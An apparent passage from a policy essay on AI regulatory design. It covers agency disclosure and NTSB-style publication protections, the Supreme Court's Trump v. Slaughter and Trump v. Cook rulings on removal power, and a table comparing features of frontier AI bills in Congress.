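Industries that seldom sue their regulators may influence them in meetings, so some agencies publish records of their contacts with companies. In many FCC proceedings, anyone who lobbies an official privately must file a summary of what they said, usually within two business days, and rivals can then reply. Baker still considers the FCC a political agency, so disclosure has not stopped companies from trying to influence it. Disclosure is still useful because it lets outsiders see who asked for what, which would also help researchers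 study jurisdictional capture. But disclosure rules usually cover only an agency's own proceedings, and companies do most of their lobbying over jurisdiction in Congress and the White House.

Protecting an investigator's ability to publish its findings may be more useful. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot regulate. Congress took it out of the Transportation Department in 1975 so that it could criticise the department's agencies. The board publishes its findings and recommendations. The FAA can reject the recommendations but cannot block their publication, and the transportation secretary must respond to them within 90 days.

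The Commerce Department's testing unit had no such protection in June 2026, when officials told it to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. A statute could require the unit to publish a summary of each evaluation by a fixed date and let an inspector general review any redactions. A president might still delay the work or replace the people doing it, but a missed deadline would be visible, and Congress could ask for an explanation.

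### What Trump v. Slaughter decided

Many older designs relied on officials whom the president could not easily fire. The founding law of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, allowed removal for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC in March 2025 without citing any of these grounds. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the administration told her only that her service was inconsistent with its priorities.

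On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had protected FTC commissioners from removal without cause. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to remove anyone who uses it. An agency uses executive power when it makes rules for private parties, decides cases against them or sues them for the government.

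The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service concludes that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of other commissions at will. That would include the NRC, whose members have a similar protection. Trump had already fired an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. The dissenting justices argued that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the founders disagreed about it.

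But in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes that decision as narrow and based on the administration's failure to let Lisa Cook argue her case.

### What Congress can still do

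An AI regulator that could block a model would be using executive power, so after *Slaughter* Congress probably could not protect the regulator's leaders from dismissal by the president. This also weakens overlapping authority. In the earlier lobbying example, a firm that needed to win over two independent agencies had a 4% chance of success. If both agencies follow the same president, winning over the White House may win over both, and the firm's chance could rise to nearly 20%, the same as with a single agency.

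The Congressional Research Service lists several tools that Congress still has. The Senate can insist on confirming an agency's leaders. Congress can require a quorum, or a supermajority that includes at least one member of the minority party. It can also require procedures such as public comment, take powers away from an agency, or divide them among several agencies.

A president can paralyse an agency that has quorum or supermajority rules by firing the minority members and leaving their seats empty. An agency without a quorum cannot loosen a rule, but it cannot enforce one either. If a developer may release a model unless the agency objects, a paralysed agency is as good for the developer as a lenient one. If the developer needs approval first, paralysis stops the release, and the industry has a reason to want the agency staffed. A licensing system therefore resists this kind of sabotage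 better, though it also lets a hostile or incompetent agency hold up useful models.

The Court also left open two questions that matter for AI. One is whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a department head, from dismissal. The director of a testing unit might qualify, so Congress could try to protect that post and see whether courts allow it. The other concerns agencies that work for Congress. The majority wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. A body like the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, could perhaps evaluate AI models and publish the results without the president's permission, but another agency would have to issue any order against a developer.

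The president cannot remove state regulators, so states can keep enforcing their own laws when a president tells federal agencies to stop. This makes a federal floor more useful after *Slaughter* than it was before.

### The frontier AI proposals

Later bills in Congress have adopted some of these designs, but all the proposals rely on the Commerce Department, so none separates safety from promoting business. The gaps in funding, appointments and publication are easiest to see in the earlier bills, whose details are public. Dashes mark unconfirmed details.

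| Design | Great American AI Act draft | House Science bill | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, revised | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal floor that lets states be stricter | Absent | — | Absent | Present | Present | Present |
| Approval needed before release | Absent | Absent | Absent | — | — | Present |
| Another body able to act if the regulator does not | Partial: attorneys general can sue | Absent | Absent for imminent catastrophic risk | — | — | — |
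| Host with no duty to promote business | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Evaluator that the developer does not choose | — | Present, but without power to compel testing | Absent | Present | Present | — |
| Funding written into the bill | Present, to 2029 | Present, to 2032 | Absent | — | — | — |
| Head confirmed by the Senate | Absent | Absent | Absent | — | — | — |
| Protected publication of findings | Absent for audits | Absent: publication is optional | Partial: redacted reports and final orders | — | — | — |
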